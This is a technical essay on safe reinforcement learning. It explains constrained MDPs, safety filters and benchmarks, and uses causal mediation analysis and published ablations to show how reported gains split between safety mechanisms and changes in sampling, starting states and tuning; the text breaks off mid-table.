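# Attributing gains in safe reinforcement learning: safety mechanisms versus changes in sampling

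## What is safe reinforcement learning, and what counts as a gain?

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains an agent by trial and error while limiting the harm it does. Researchers want it for robots, self-driving cars and medical dosing, and they also use it to keep language models from producing harmful text. A typical paper proposes a new training method, compares it with older methods on simulated tasks, and reports a better score. It is often hard to tell what produced the better score, because most methods add a safety mechanism, a part intended to reduce unsafe behaviour, and most of them also change the experience the agent learns from, whether or not the designers intended it. The gain can come from the mechanism, the changed experience, or both.

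### A robot, a goal and some hazards

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a suite of simulated tasks. In one of them, a small robot moves on a flat floor where one circle is its goal and several others are hazards it should stay out of. At every time step the robot reads its sensors and chooses how hard to drive and turn. The rule that turns sensor readings into actions is its policy, in practice a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. After each step the simulator returns a reward, a number that is positive when the robot has moved closer to the goal and larger when it arrives. A new goal then appears elsewhere. An episode is one run of 1,000 steps, after which the simulator rearranges the floor. The sum of the rewards in an episode is its return, and training adjusts the policy to increase the return.

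The hazards aren't solid, so the robot can drive through them, and the reward doesn't penalise this. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a faster benchmark with its own version of this task, plots the paths of two trained robots over one episode each. The robot trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that uses no safety information) cut through the hazards and reached 33 goals. The other was trained with CRPO, a method that switches to reducing unsafe behaviour whenever there is too much of it. It went round most of the hazards and reached 31 goals.

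Algorithms also differ in which experience they use. An on-policy algorithm learns only from what its current policy has just done. The robot drives for a batch of steps, and the algorithm updates the policy and discards the batch. Reusing the batch would bias the estimates because an older policy produced it, according to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). An off-policy algorithm can learn from a policy other than the one it is improving. It stores past steps in a replay buffer and samples them repeatedly, so it needs fewer interactions with the environment, according to *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). When Tomilin and colleagues ran the off-policy algorithm SAC, it learned from each step about 16 times on average.

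### Putting a limit on cost

The standard way to write "reach the goal, but stay out of the hazards" is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It adds a second signal, the cost, which counts or grades unsafe events and stays separate from the reward. In Safety Gym the cost c is 1 on any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. For a policy π, the expected return and expected cost are

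J_r(π) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t r_t ]  and  J_c(π) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t c_t ],

where γ is a discount factor that makes later steps count for less. The problem is then to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

with the limit d chosen by a person. In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind Safety Gym, dropped the discount and set d at 25. Over 1,000 steps, that lets the robot spend 2.5% of its time doing something unsafe.

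The limit applies to an average, so one episode with 50 unsafe steps and another with none satisfy it together. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, describes seven ways of writing the constraint. Some are much stricter, such as a limit that must hold at every step with probability 1. Most experiments use the expected-cost version.

To solve it, many algorithms fold the constraint into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a weight on cost that can't go below zero:

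L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d).

For any fixed λ, the term λd does not depend on the policy, so maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc in place of r. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy on that adjusted reward and updating the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + α (J_c(π) − d)),

where α is a step size. Suppose α is 0.01 and the robot's cost is 97. Each update then raises λ by 0.72, and hazards become steadily more expensive. Once the cost has fallen to 20, each update lowers λ by 0.05. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe λ as the price of violating the constraint. Under suitable mathematical conditions the alternation settles on the best policy within the limit. With neural networks it tends to swing back and forth across the limit instead.

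### Three families of safety mechanism

The multiplier belongs to the first family, constraints whose weight adapts during training. PPO-Lagrangian, the simplest version, adds the update above to PPO. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) computes a new penalty at every update, and other related methods smooth changes in λ. These methods trade off return and cost differently. Across 18 Safety Gym tasks, Ray and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian kept on average 24% of PPO's return but removed nearly all of its excess cost, while CPO kept 78% of the return and 59% of the excess cost.

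A fixed penalty is simpler because the designer chooses the weight on cost once, before training, and doesn't change it. OpenAI compared this to a driver who earns a fare for each trip and pays a set fine for each collision. If the fares are high enough, the driver earns more by driving recklessly. Nobody can work out beforehand what collision rate a given fine will produce, and a penalty that is too severe may stop the agent learning anything. A weight that keeps cost within the limit at one difficulty can also fail at another. In *CRAX*, the same penalty weight left the robot in the Goal task with a final cost of 10 on the easiest level, 50 on the middle one and 88 on the hardest, against a limit of 25.

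A safety filter, also known as a shield or run-time assurance, changes the actions rather than the objective. It checks each action the policy proposes and replaces the unsafe ones, for instance with the nearest action that keeps a car at a minimum distance from the vehicle ahead. Unlike either kind of penalty, a filter can keep the robot safe from the first step of training, before the policy has learned anything. But somebody must supply or learn a usable test of which actions are dangerous. The robot's action may also differ from the one the policy chose, and the learning algorithm has to account for the difference.

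### The policy chooses its own data

In supervised learning, a programmer who trains a network to recognise photographs can change the training objective as often as she likes without changing the photographs. A robot that learns by driving collects its data as it learns. Its current policy determines where it goes and therefore what it records, and those recordings shape the next policy.

The state visitation distribution describes this precisely. It gives how often a policy reaches each state s, and Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, define its discounted form as

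d_π(s) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s | π),

averaged over the possible starting states. (The subscript distinguishes it from the cost limit d.) Expected cost depends on the policy through this distribution and through the actions taken in each state:

J_c(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ_s d_π(s) Σ_a π(a|s) c(s, a).

The same formula holds for return, with r in place of c.

For the robot the link is even more direct, because its cost is the number of steps it spends in hazards. A limit of 25 in 1,000 restricts how often it may visit certain parts of the floor. A constraint that works on this task must therefore change the state visitation distribution, which changes the data an on-policy learner receives. As λ rises, the policy turns away from hazards, the next batch contains more open floor, and the robot gets more practice at steering there. It also gets less practice at recognising hazards, so the cost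 may later rise again.

Designers often change the sampling directly as well, though none of that requires it. They may end an episode at the first violation, start episodes in chosen places, or replay dangerous moments more often than ordinary ones. These changes are separate from the safety mechanism, and an agent without one could use them too.

### Four things a paper may call a gain

The most obvious gain is a higher return at the same cost. Ray and colleagues proposed a strict ranking of agents. Any agent that breaks the cost limit is worse than any agent that meets it. If two agents meet the limit after equal amounts of training, one is better if it has a higher return or a lower cost during training and is no worse on the other measure. How close two costs must be to count as the same is a separate question.

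A lower cost at the same return is also a gain, though its value depends on the starting cost. In a CMDP with a cost limit of 25, reducing cost from 97 to 25 makes an unacceptable policy acceptable, but reducing it from 20 to 10 counts for nothing. The Safety Gym paper defends this because safety requirements usually have a point beyond which further reduction is of little use. Often both cost and return change. On the speed-limit tasks in *Safety-Gymnasium*, PPO-Lagrangian cut PPO's cost by 98% but also cut its reward by 45%, which is a trade-off, though possibly a very good one.

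Reducing violations during training matters most when a robot has to learn in the real world. Safety Gym measures these violations by the cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps. Tomilin and colleagues count only the cost above the limit. On a task where a humanoid robot must run under a speed limit, they found that three of the four constrained methods they tracked broke the limit during training, which final scores would not show because all four finished within it. Sampling can affect violations during training as much as any constraint. Ray and colleagues pointed out that standard methods without a replay buffer must keep experiencing unsafe events to keep learning about them, so storing past events might reduce new ones even if the safety mechanism is unchanged.

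The last kind of gain is reaching a given performance with fewer samples, meaning fewer steps in the environment. *CRAX* measures this by the area under the reward curve, scaled so that a method that reaches the best final reward early scores near 1. Of the four methods, P3O, which raises its penalty while the limit is exceeded, learned fastest, averaging 0.59 against 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian. It also had the worst record of violations during training, so a comparison of learning speed alone would rank the least safe learner first.

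### The usual benchmarks

Safety Gym combines three robots, three tasks and three levels of difficulty into 27 environments. Nine of these contain no hazards and are meant for debugging, and the other 18 are constrained. Each run yields the policy's return, its cost per episode, and the cost rate over training.

Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, replaced software unsupported since 2021 and added more robots, speed limits, camera input and multi-agent tasks. It reports reward as a multiple of PPO's reward and cost as a multiple of the cost limit. Tomilin and colleagues call it the most widely used benchmark of its kind.

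*OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) often appears in the same list, but it is a library of algorithms and has no tasks of its own. It collects dozens of methods and sorts them by how they use data (on-policy, off-policy, from a stored dataset, or with a learned model of the environment) and by how they handle the constraint. A shared library helps because implementations of the same algorithm can perform very differently. The Safety-Gymnasium team compared three implementations of CPO on the robot's Goal task. Their own earned 0.78 of PPO's reward at 1.10 times the cost limit, OpenAI's earned 0.81 at 1.99 times the limit, and a third earned 0.28 at 2.05 times the limit.

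### A better score from different ground

On the middle level of the Goal task in *CRAX*, all the methods trained for 500 million steps under a cost limit of 25.

| Method | Use of cost | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | none | 30.0 | 97.3 |
| FOCOPS | adaptive weight, with restricted policy updates | 73.3 | 24.6 |
| P3O | penalty that grows while the limit is exceeded | 64.1 | 23.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | multiplier | 16.7 | 7.3 |
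| PPOSauté | remaining safety budget added to the observations | 61.3 | 126.9 |

FOCOPS earned more than twice PPO's return at a quarter of its cost. The constraint can't have raised the best achievable return, because it only removes policies from the choice. PPO could have found any policy that FOCOPS could, so its return must have been well below the best possible, and something about the FOCOPS run helped the robot learn.

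FOCOPS's result may be due to the constraint. Half the hazards on this level are solid, so a robot penalised for every collision may spend less time stuck against obstacles and more time practising the route to the goal. The result may also be due to FOCOPS's policy update, which differs from PPO's in ways unrelated to safety. The other results show that, on this task, obeying the limit was neither necessary for a high return nor enough to produce one. PPOSauté doubled PPO's return while breaking the limit by more than PPO did, and PPO-Lagrangian stayed well within the limit but earned about half as much as PPO.

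This also happens on another benchmark, Safety-Gymnasium. On a task where the robot pushes a box, Ji and colleagues found that RCPO, a multiplier method, earned 5.3 times PPO's reward while staying within the cost limit. PPO-Lagrangian, which also uses a multiplier, earned slightly less than PPO on the same task and exceeded the limit.

The costs alone show that the robots in the table drove over different ground. FOCOPS ended with a better policy and learned it from states that PPO visited less often or not at all. We cannot tell from the final scores how much of the 43-point difference in return would remain if both had learned from the same states.

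## What would it mean for the constraint, and not the data, to cause the gain?

FOCOPS's 43-point lead over PPO is a difference between two training methods as they actually ran. Claiming that the constraint caused part of this lead means making a claim about other runs, such as one in which PPO learned from the states that FOCOPS visited. Statisticians call the result of each such run a potential outcome and give it a symbol, whether or not anyone has carried out the run.

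### Four training runs

Let Y(m, s) be the average result of training over many seeds (the numbers that fix each run's randomness). Here m is 1 if the safety mechanism is on and 0 if it is off, and s is 1 if the learner uses a new sampling scheme and 0 if it uses the standard one. Y can be return, cost or any other measure, as long as the same measure is used throughout.

The usual published comparison sets the full method, Y(1,1), against a baseline with neither change, Y(0,0). Simple algebra splits the difference into three parts:

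Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)] + [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)] + [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)].

The brackets hold, in order, the effect of the mechanism alone, the effect of the sampling alone, and their interaction, which is the part of the joint effect that neither produces alone. Here is an invented example, with returns:

| | Standard sampling | New sampling |
|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 10 | 15 |
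| Safety mechanism | 11 | 18 |

The total gain of 8 splits into 1 for the mechanism, 5 for the sampling and 2 for the interaction. A paper that named its method after the constraint and reported a rise from 10 to 18 would lead most readers to think the constraint added 8 points. If Y(1,0) had been 17 and Y(0,1) had been 11, the split would have been 7, 1 and 0, and the paper would have reported the same rise.

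The 2-point interaction can't be credited to either component alone. Perhaps the new sampling scheme replays dangerous moments more often, which gives the constraint more unsafe steps to learn from. In that case the 2 points require both changes, and any rule for dividing them is a convention. Removing one component at a time from the full method counts these points twice, because they are part of both the 3-point drop without the mechanism and the 7-point drop without the new sampling. The size of the interaction also depends on whether the effects are assumed to add or multiply. If they multiply, the mechanism's factor of 1.1 and the sampling's factor of 1.5 raise the baseline return of 10 to a predicted 16.5, which leaves 1.5 points unexplained instead of 2.

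Real interactions can be much bigger. PPO differs from an older algorithm, TRPO, in its rule for updating the policy and in a set of coding choices, such as rescaling the reward, neither of which has anything to do with safety. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) tested all four combinations of these two differences. On a task with a simulated humanoid, PPO beat TRPO by 220 points. Changing only the update rule added 88 points to TRPO's score, changing only the coding choices added 444, and the interaction was −312. TRPO with the coding choices therefore did better than PPO, which can't be inferred from the 220-point gap alone.

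### When the designer changes the sampling

In a clinical trial, a co-intervention is a treatment that patients receive besides the one being tested. If patients and doctors know who is getting the new drug, they may use other drugs differently in the two groups, which biases the comparison, according to the James Lind Library's *Co-intervention bias*. Trialists therefore report these extra treatments. The EQUATOR Network's *24b. Concomitant Care* gives the example of a hydroxychloroquine trial in which 47 of the 75 patients on the drug and 48 of the 75 on standard care also took antivirals. Because these counts are nearly equal, readers can see that antivirals don't explain any difference between the groups.

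In reinforcement learning, designers usually add the co-intervention themselves and describe it as part of the method. In *Guardian*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play Atari games using a stored dataset plus 100,000 steps of new play. Their method, RLPD-GX, has a safety filter that replaces each forbidden action with the nearest permitted one, as well as two sampling schedules. One schedule starts with short, closely spaced sequences of play and gradually spaces them out. The other starts with mostly stored data and moves towards an even mix of stored and new data.

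An experimenter can use the filter without the schedules, or the schedules without the filter, so all four cells are ordinary training runs. Cai and colleagues report an average score 45% above earlier methods that combine stored and new data. That figure compares Y(1,1) with Y(0,0), so it doesn't show how much the filter contributed. They also ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component to measure its contribution, and concluded that the schedules were critical for fast and stable learning, so by their own account some of the gain comes from sampling.

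### When the constraint changes the data

The filter in RLPD-GX also changes the data by itself. The game executes only the permitted action, and the replay buffer stores only what the game executed, so the agent's new experience contains no forbidden actions and none of their consequences. An experimenter therefore cannot turn the filter on and still collect the unsafe steps. A cost constraint also changes an on-policy learner's data, because the policy being trained is the one that collects the data, as Li, Kooij and Spaan explain in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026). In both cases the change in data is a mediator, which means that the safety mechanism causes it and part of the mechanism's effect passes through it.

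The constraint gets credit for a gain from changed data only if it caused the change. If a designer also adds a replay schedule that would add 5 points on its own, the constraint did not cause those 5 points. But if the constraint sends the robot over more useful ground and the robot learns more there, the constraint caused that improvement. Similarly, an exercise programme that lowers blood pressure by making people lose weight has still lowered their blood pressure. When the changed data is a mediator in this way, the constraint causes both the gain that comes through the data and the gain that doesn't, and the remaining question is how large each one is.

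### Direct and indirect effects

Medical statisticians have worked on this question for decades. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches in some patients, who then take aspirin. The aspirin may itself affect the disease or change how well the drug works, so the drug has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect one through aspirin.

Let S(m) be the data that a training run collects when the mechanism is set to m. The second argument of Y now stands for these data instead of a scheme the designer chose. An unconstrained run gives Y(0, S(0)) and a constrained run gives Y(1, S(1)). The table applies Pearl's definitions to the invented returns. The column for standard sampling now stands for the unconstrained run's data, and the other column for the constrained run's data.

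| Effect | Definition | Training experiment | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Y(1, S(1)) − Y(0, S(0)) | Train with and without the constraint and let each run collect its own data | 8 |
| Controlled direct | Y(1, s) − Y(0, s) | Train both learners on the same data s, chosen by the experimenter | 1 or 3, depending on s |
| Natural direct | Y(1, S(0)) − Y(0, S(0)) | Train a constrained learner on the data from an unconstrained run | 1 |
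| Natural indirect | Y(0, S(1)) − Y(0, S(0)) | Train an unconstrained learner on the data from a constrained run | 5 |

The controlled and natural direct effects can differ greatly. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when on a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect for this patient is zero, because it keeps aspirin use as it would be without the drug, at none. The controlled direct effect is also zero without aspirin but positive with it.

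If an unconstrained robot collected all its data on open floor, the cost would be 0 at every step and the adjusted reward r − λc would equal r. A Lagrangian learner trained on this data would learn the same policy as an unconstrained one, so the natural direct effect would be zero. On a dataset with many hazards, the same constraint might make a large difference.

In the example, the natural direct and indirect effects add up to 6, but the total effect is 8. Pearl shows that the two always add up to the total in linear models, but here the constraint and the data interact. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, set out two ways to make the effects add up to the total, which go back to a 1992 paper by Robins and Greenland. One keeps the direct effect at 1 and measures the indirect effect with the constraint on, which gives 18 − 11 =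 7. The other keeps the indirect effect at 5 and measures the direct effect on the constrained run's data, which gives 18 − 15 = 3. They differ only in which effect includes the 2 points of interaction. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes Tyler VanderWeele's four-part version, which lists those 2 points separately as a mediated interaction. Two papers could therefore report direct effects of 1 and 3 from the same four numbers, and both would be correct.

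### Which of these experiments can anyone run?

Anyone who can train the agent can measure the constraint's total effect by training with and without it, changing nothing else, and repeating the comparison over enough seeds. If the method introduces no other change alongside the constraint, the usual published comparison already does this.

Measuring the controlled direct effect requires a learner that can use data it didn't collect. That rules out PPO and its constrained variants unless the experimenter also changes the algorithm. The experimenter also has to choose the data, and in the example, one choice would make the constraint look three times as useful as the other.

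Natural effects are much harder to measure in medicine. Pearl points out that finding out how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken on the drug requires giving them the drug, and then they are no longer untreated. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that randomising the exposure is not enough to separate the two routes, even in a crossover trial where each person tries both treatments. If the exposure and the intermediate interact, the routes remain inseparable even when the trial also randomly assigns a treatment that blocks the intermediate. Such a trial can still estimate how much of the effect blocking would remove, which is 7 of the 8 points in the example.

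An experimenter can record everything that a learner experiences in a training run, which isn't possible with a patient. The recorded data from an unconstrained run is S(0). A constrained learner can start from the same network weights and receive the same steps in the same order, which gives Y(1, S(0)) for that seed. This is a form of tandem training, in which a passive learner trains on exactly the data that an active learner generates. The passive learner can't act on its mistakes and see what follows, which is a limitation of this method. A recording from a physical robot would also work, although someone would eventually have to test the resulting policy on the robot.

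Comparing existing runs of constrained and unconstrained robots that spent equally long in hazards means adjusting for an intermediate variable, time in hazards. Robins and Greenland call this the most common way to estimate direct effects, but warn that it can give a biased answer. An unconstrained robot may have spent little time in hazards because it had barely learned to move, while a constrained robot with the same figure may be driving round the hazards at full speed. Part of the difference attributed to the constraint would then reflect a lucky or unlucky start.

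Robins and colleagues pose the question differently, using the example of a nicotine-free cigarette. Suppose that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other substances in a cigarette cause them only in other ways. A trial of nicotine-free cigarettes would then measure the direct effect of smoking. Researchers wouldn't need to know what each smoker's blood pressure would have been without smoking, because the trial splits the treatment into two parts and doesn't intervene on the mediator.

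A safe learning method may split in the same way, with one switch for the constraint on updates and another for the constraint on data collection. RLPD-GX has close equivalents of both. Its filter controls which actions the game executes, and a separate rule leaves forbidden actions out of the agent's estimates of future reward. COX-Q, an off-policy method from Li and colleagues, penalises cost when it updates its policy. It collects data with a second policy that explores more, and it restricts that exploration where it would push expected cost over the limit. The two switches give four combinations, each of which is a normal training run.

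This isolates the two routes only if the switch on updates leaves the data unchanged, and in COX-Q it doesn't. The exploring policy takes the learned policy's average action and shifts it, so a constraint on the learned policy also affects where the agent explores. The experiment still shows what each switch does, which may be all a designer needs, but the effect of the update switch isn't purely direct. According to *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012), a natural direct effect has empirical meaning only once someone specifies how to carry out the intervention in practice. For most constrained learners, that means supplying the data from another source, such as a recording.

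### Does the split matter if people only use the whole method?

A practical engineer might say it doesn't matter whether the constraint or the data caused the gain, because nobody will deploy only half of RLPD-GX, and a robot that avoids hazards is useful however it learned to do so.

Medical researchers debated this question in the 1960s. The James Lind Library's *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials* retells an example that the French statisticians Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch published in 1967. A trial compares radiotherapy alone with radiotherapy after 30 days of a drug meant to make the tumour more sensitive to radiation. If doctors want to know whether the drug makes radiotherapy work better, the patients who don't get the drug should also wait until day 31 to start radiotherapy, so that the drug is the only difference. If doctors want to know which treatment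 to give, these patients should start at once, as they would in a hospital. The delay then counts as a disadvantage of using the drug. Schwartz and Lellouch called the first kind of trial explanatory and the second pragmatic.

Armitage (1998), in *Attitudes in Clinical Trials*, thought the distinction between trials that study a mechanism and trials that guide the choice of treatment was too sharp, since investigators usually want to learn about both from the same trial. He added that ethics and money rule out all but very small trials of treatments that no doctor would seriously use. Simulated robots remove the ethical problem, so an experimenter can run Y(0,1), an agent with the new sampling and no safety mechanism, using only computing time.

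The engineer is right when the choice is between finished systems. A company with two trained controllers for the same robot should test both under the conditions it expects and take the better one. The total effect is also the right quantity for choosing between two training methods that people will use unchanged on the same tasks. Pearl uses it the same way to decide whether a drug benefits a population with its existing aspirin habits. But there may be options besides the two controllers. In the example, an engineer who looks only at 10 and 18 won't learn that the new sampling reaches 15 without any safety mechanism, which may be worth knowing if the mechanism is expensive to build.

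The objection fails when somebody wants to use the mechanism elsewhere. Pearl gives the example of a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots directly but also prevents pregnancies, which themselves cause clots. The pill's total effect depends on how likely the women in a population are to become pregnant, whereas its direct effect is biological and more stable, so it carries over better to other populations. A safety mechanism can have the same problem. If the new sampling scheme starts episodes in thousands of chosen positions, it may be impractical on a physical robot, and a team that transfers only the constraint should expect a gain closer to 1 point than 8. Even that estimate is uncertain, because the direct effect may change with the robot and the task.

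Safety arguments also require separating the effect of the constraint from the effect of the data. Suppose a robot's cost fell from 97 to 20 after its designers added a constraint and began every episode far from the hazards, and that the new starting places alone would have lowered the cost to 22. The designers could truthfully report that the constrained robot met a limit of 25, but they would have very little evidence that the constraint keeps it safe. They would need that evidence in a warehouse, where the robot would start each job wherever the last one ended, possibly near a hazard.

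A mediator can weaken the argument too. One policy may have a low cost because it encountered many hazards in training and learned to avoid them, and another because it trained almost entirely on open floor. The two could score the same on the benchmark but behave very differently after somebody pushes the robot into a hazard.

People who design the next method probably need the split most. They would focus mainly on the sampling if the parts were 1, 5 and 2, and on the constraint if they were 7, 1 and 0. When the constraint itself changes the data, their problem is like one Pearl describes, in which a manufacturer wants to stop a drug from causing headaches and has to know whether it will still work once patients take less aspirin. A robot's designer might likewise want to put hazards back into the training data of a constrained learner. The natural direct effect estimates how much of the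 constraint's benefit would remain if the data went back to what an unconstrained robot collects.

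## Do reported gains survive when starting states, episode endings and tuning are made equal?

Training a robot with and without a constraint measures the constraint's total effect only if nothing else differs. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tried to reproduce earlier safe reinforcement learning results with the original code. They found that the published comparisons often made the problem easier for the safe method or harder for the baseline. Once they allowed for this, "almost all the improvements claimed by the authors" disappeared.

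### Three ways to favour the safe method

Some researchers changed the starting states for the safe method only. A pendulum that starts nearly upright only has to stay there, whereas one that starts further from upright has to get back up first. If only the baseline gets the difficult starts, it will learn more slowly even if the safety mechanism has no effect.

Other comparisons let the baseline's episodes continue after a crash that no real machine would survive. The baseline then spends part of its training learning what to do afterwards, which a filtered agent never needs to learn. Hamilton and colleagues would end the episode at a crash but not at a recoverable violation, such as breaking a speed limit.

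The last problem was that researchers had tuned the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) for the safe method but not for the baseline. Tuning is neither a safety mechanism nor a sampling change, so even testing all four combinations of those two would not reveal its effect if the tuning differed between combinations.

Hamilton and colleagues don't name the papers they tried to replicate or give figures for the gains that disappeared, so theirs is a firsthand report that readers can't check. Hamilton's 2022 doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, attributes the faster learning in some pendulum experiments to safe trials that started closer to vertical. With equal starts, the safe method often learned more slowly than the baseline, but the dissertation gives no figures for this either.

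Hamilton names one paper as an example of the claims questioned in the dissertation. In *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) added a safety filter to two standard algorithms, TRPO and DDPG, and reported much faster learning on a pendulum and in a line of five simulated cars. Hamilton doesn't say that this gain was one of those that disappeared, but the paper leaves room for doubt. Its description of the pendulum experiment gives no range of starting angles. In the car experiment, the gap between cars fell far below zero under plain DDPG, which suggests that the simulation kept running after a collision. The filtered learners also had a rough model of the physics, which the plain ones lacked. Cheng and colleagues note that plain TRPO sometimes found a controller as good as the filtered one, depending on the seed.

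### How much can tuning alone change?

Tomilin and colleagues varied the learning rate of four methods on the easiest level of a pushing task. Every method finished within one point of the cost limit of 25, so only the returns differed. At the lowest learning rate, one method earned 49.8 and the other three earned between 8.5 and 20.9. At ten times that rate, the same method earned 47.7 and came last, while the others earned between 51.4 and 60.2. A researcher could have reported either ranking without changing any safety mechanism. Each figure averages only three seeds, but chance alone probably doesn't explain the fivefold rise in one method's return.

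In the same benchmark, a tenfold change in one safety-specific setting moved returns by less than 9%. The learning rate mattered far more, and an unconstrained baseline has one too. If researchers tune it only for the safe method, they give that method a gain the baseline might also have had.

The same thing happens outside safe learning. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recounts that SimPLe, a method for learning Atari games from little play, was reported to beat an older method, Rainbow. Another team then tuned Rainbow properly and found it significantly stronger. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that tuning can greatly improve published baselines and change their order, and it offers tuned baselines for download so that researchers needn't repeat the work. When a learner gets help from an existing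 controller, that controller needs fair tuning too. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) points out that a badly tuned controller leaves the learner more room to improve.

Giving every method identical settings can be unfair, since settings that suit one may make another perform badly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends giving each algorithm a comparable opportunity to perform well, which usually means a similar tuning budget.

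### 880 agents under the same conditions

Hamilton and colleagues then ran their own comparison, using the same starting states, episode endings and hyperparameters for every agent on a given task and algorithm. They trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 set-ups, using PPO (on-policy) and SAC (off-policy).

The simplest task was to keep a pendulum within one radian of upright. It started at a random angle of up to 0.8 radians, and the episode ended if it passed the limit. In the other two tasks, one in two dimensions and one in three, a spacecraft had to dock with another. The craft started at rest 100 to 150 metres away and had to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and arriving any faster counted as a crash. The main safety constraint was a speed limit that fell as the craft got closer and was about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres.

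The experiments used four kinds of filter, which differ in how they check safety and how they intervene. An explicit filter uses a safe region defined in advance, while an implicit filter simulates a backup controller to check whether it could still keep the craft safe. When intervention is needed, a simplex filter switches to the backup controller, and an active set-invariance filter (ASIF) makes the smallest correction that keeps the craft safe.

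There were five training configurations:

| Configuration | Filter during training | Penalty | Action recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | no | none | the agent's |
| Penalty only | no | for breaking a safety limit | the agent's |
| Filter only | yes | none | the agent's |
| Filter and penalty | yes | for each intervention | the agent's |
| Corrected action | yes | none | the one executed |

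Comparing the baseline with "penalty only" isolates the effect of the penalty, and comparing the baseline with "filter only" isolates the effect of the filter. "Filter and penalty" shows whether the two work better together. "Corrected action" differs from "filter only" only in which action the learner records, but this change stopped nearly all learning on the docking tasks under PPO.

The top four rows are almost a factorial design, which would run every combination of filter and penalty, but the penalties differ. The published reward table lists a penalty of 0.001 for an intervention and at least 0.1 for speeding, so the penalty in "filter and penalty" may have been a hundred times weaker than the one in "penalty only".

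### What the penalty and the filter each added

Hamilton and colleagues evaluated the agents with the filter switched off, and preferred the faster learner when final results were similar. The agent trained with a penalty but no filter was consistently among the best. Under PPO, training with both often beat the penalty alone, but they recommend using both only when training itself has to be safe.

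These are the PPO docking results for the explicit simplex filter, which the researchers rated the best of the four filters for training. All tests were run without the filter, and success is the share of tests in which the craft docked.

| Configuration | 2D success | 2D return | 3D success | 3D return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.47 | −19.6 | 0.23 | −23.7 |
| Penalty only | 0.68 | 1.7 | 0.89 | 2.0 |
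| Filter only | 0.83 | −18.3 | 0.55 | −21.8 |
| Filter and penalty | 0.89 | 2.1 | 0.93 | 2.1 |
| Corrected action | 0.00 | −22.7 | 0.00 | −22.7 |

The combination looks best here. Across both docking tasks and all four filters, agents trained with it docked more often than those trained with the penalty alone in six of eight cases, but they had a higher return in only three. Many of the filter-trained agents docked by speeding once the filter was removed. With the explicit ASIF filter in 2D, for example, they docked in 80% of tests and broke a safety limit on 153 steps per episode, compared with 69% and about one step for the penalty alone.

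In the remaining two cases, the combination docked much less often. With the implicit simplex filter in 2D, it succeeded in 46% of tests, compared with 93% for the penalty alone. With the implicit ASIF filter in 3D, it never docked. When Hamilton and colleagues tested with that filter on, it intervened on practically every step, so the agents probably had almost no control of the craft during training. The filter looks faulty or badly matched, so I wouldn't count this result against filters in general.

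The results for unfiltered agents also show how much of this could be noise. Hamilton and colleagues trained a new set of unfiltered agents alongside each filter, although the filter played no part in their training. In 2D, the four sets of penalty-only agents docked in 68%, 69%, 93% and 76% of tests. These repeats of one experiment, with ten agents each, differ by up to 24 points, more than the combination's 21-point lead in the table. When the repeats are pooled, the penalty-only agents docked in 76% of tests in 2D and 84% in 3D, against 89% and 93% for the combination. The filter may well have helped, but by less than the table suggests, and each figure for filtered agents comes from a single set of ten.

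On the pendulum, average scores were almost the same with and without a filter once starts and endings were equal. PPO agents averaged 987 out of a possible 1,000 without the filter and 988 with it, and SAC agents averaged 983 either way. PPO learned faster with the filter, which partly supports the kind of claim Cheng and colleagues had made, but SAC learned more slowly with it.

### Testing with the filter on and off

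A filter can raise a score in two ways: the agent may learn better with it, or the filter may simply correct the agent's mistakes during the test. Hamilton and colleagues therefore tested every trained agent with the filter on and again with it off. These are the success rates for PPO with the implicit simplex filter:

| Task and training | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| 2D, baseline | 0.73 | 0.27 |
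| 2D, filter only | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| 2D, filter and penalty | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 3D, filter only | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 3D, filter and penalty | 0.89 | 0.92 |

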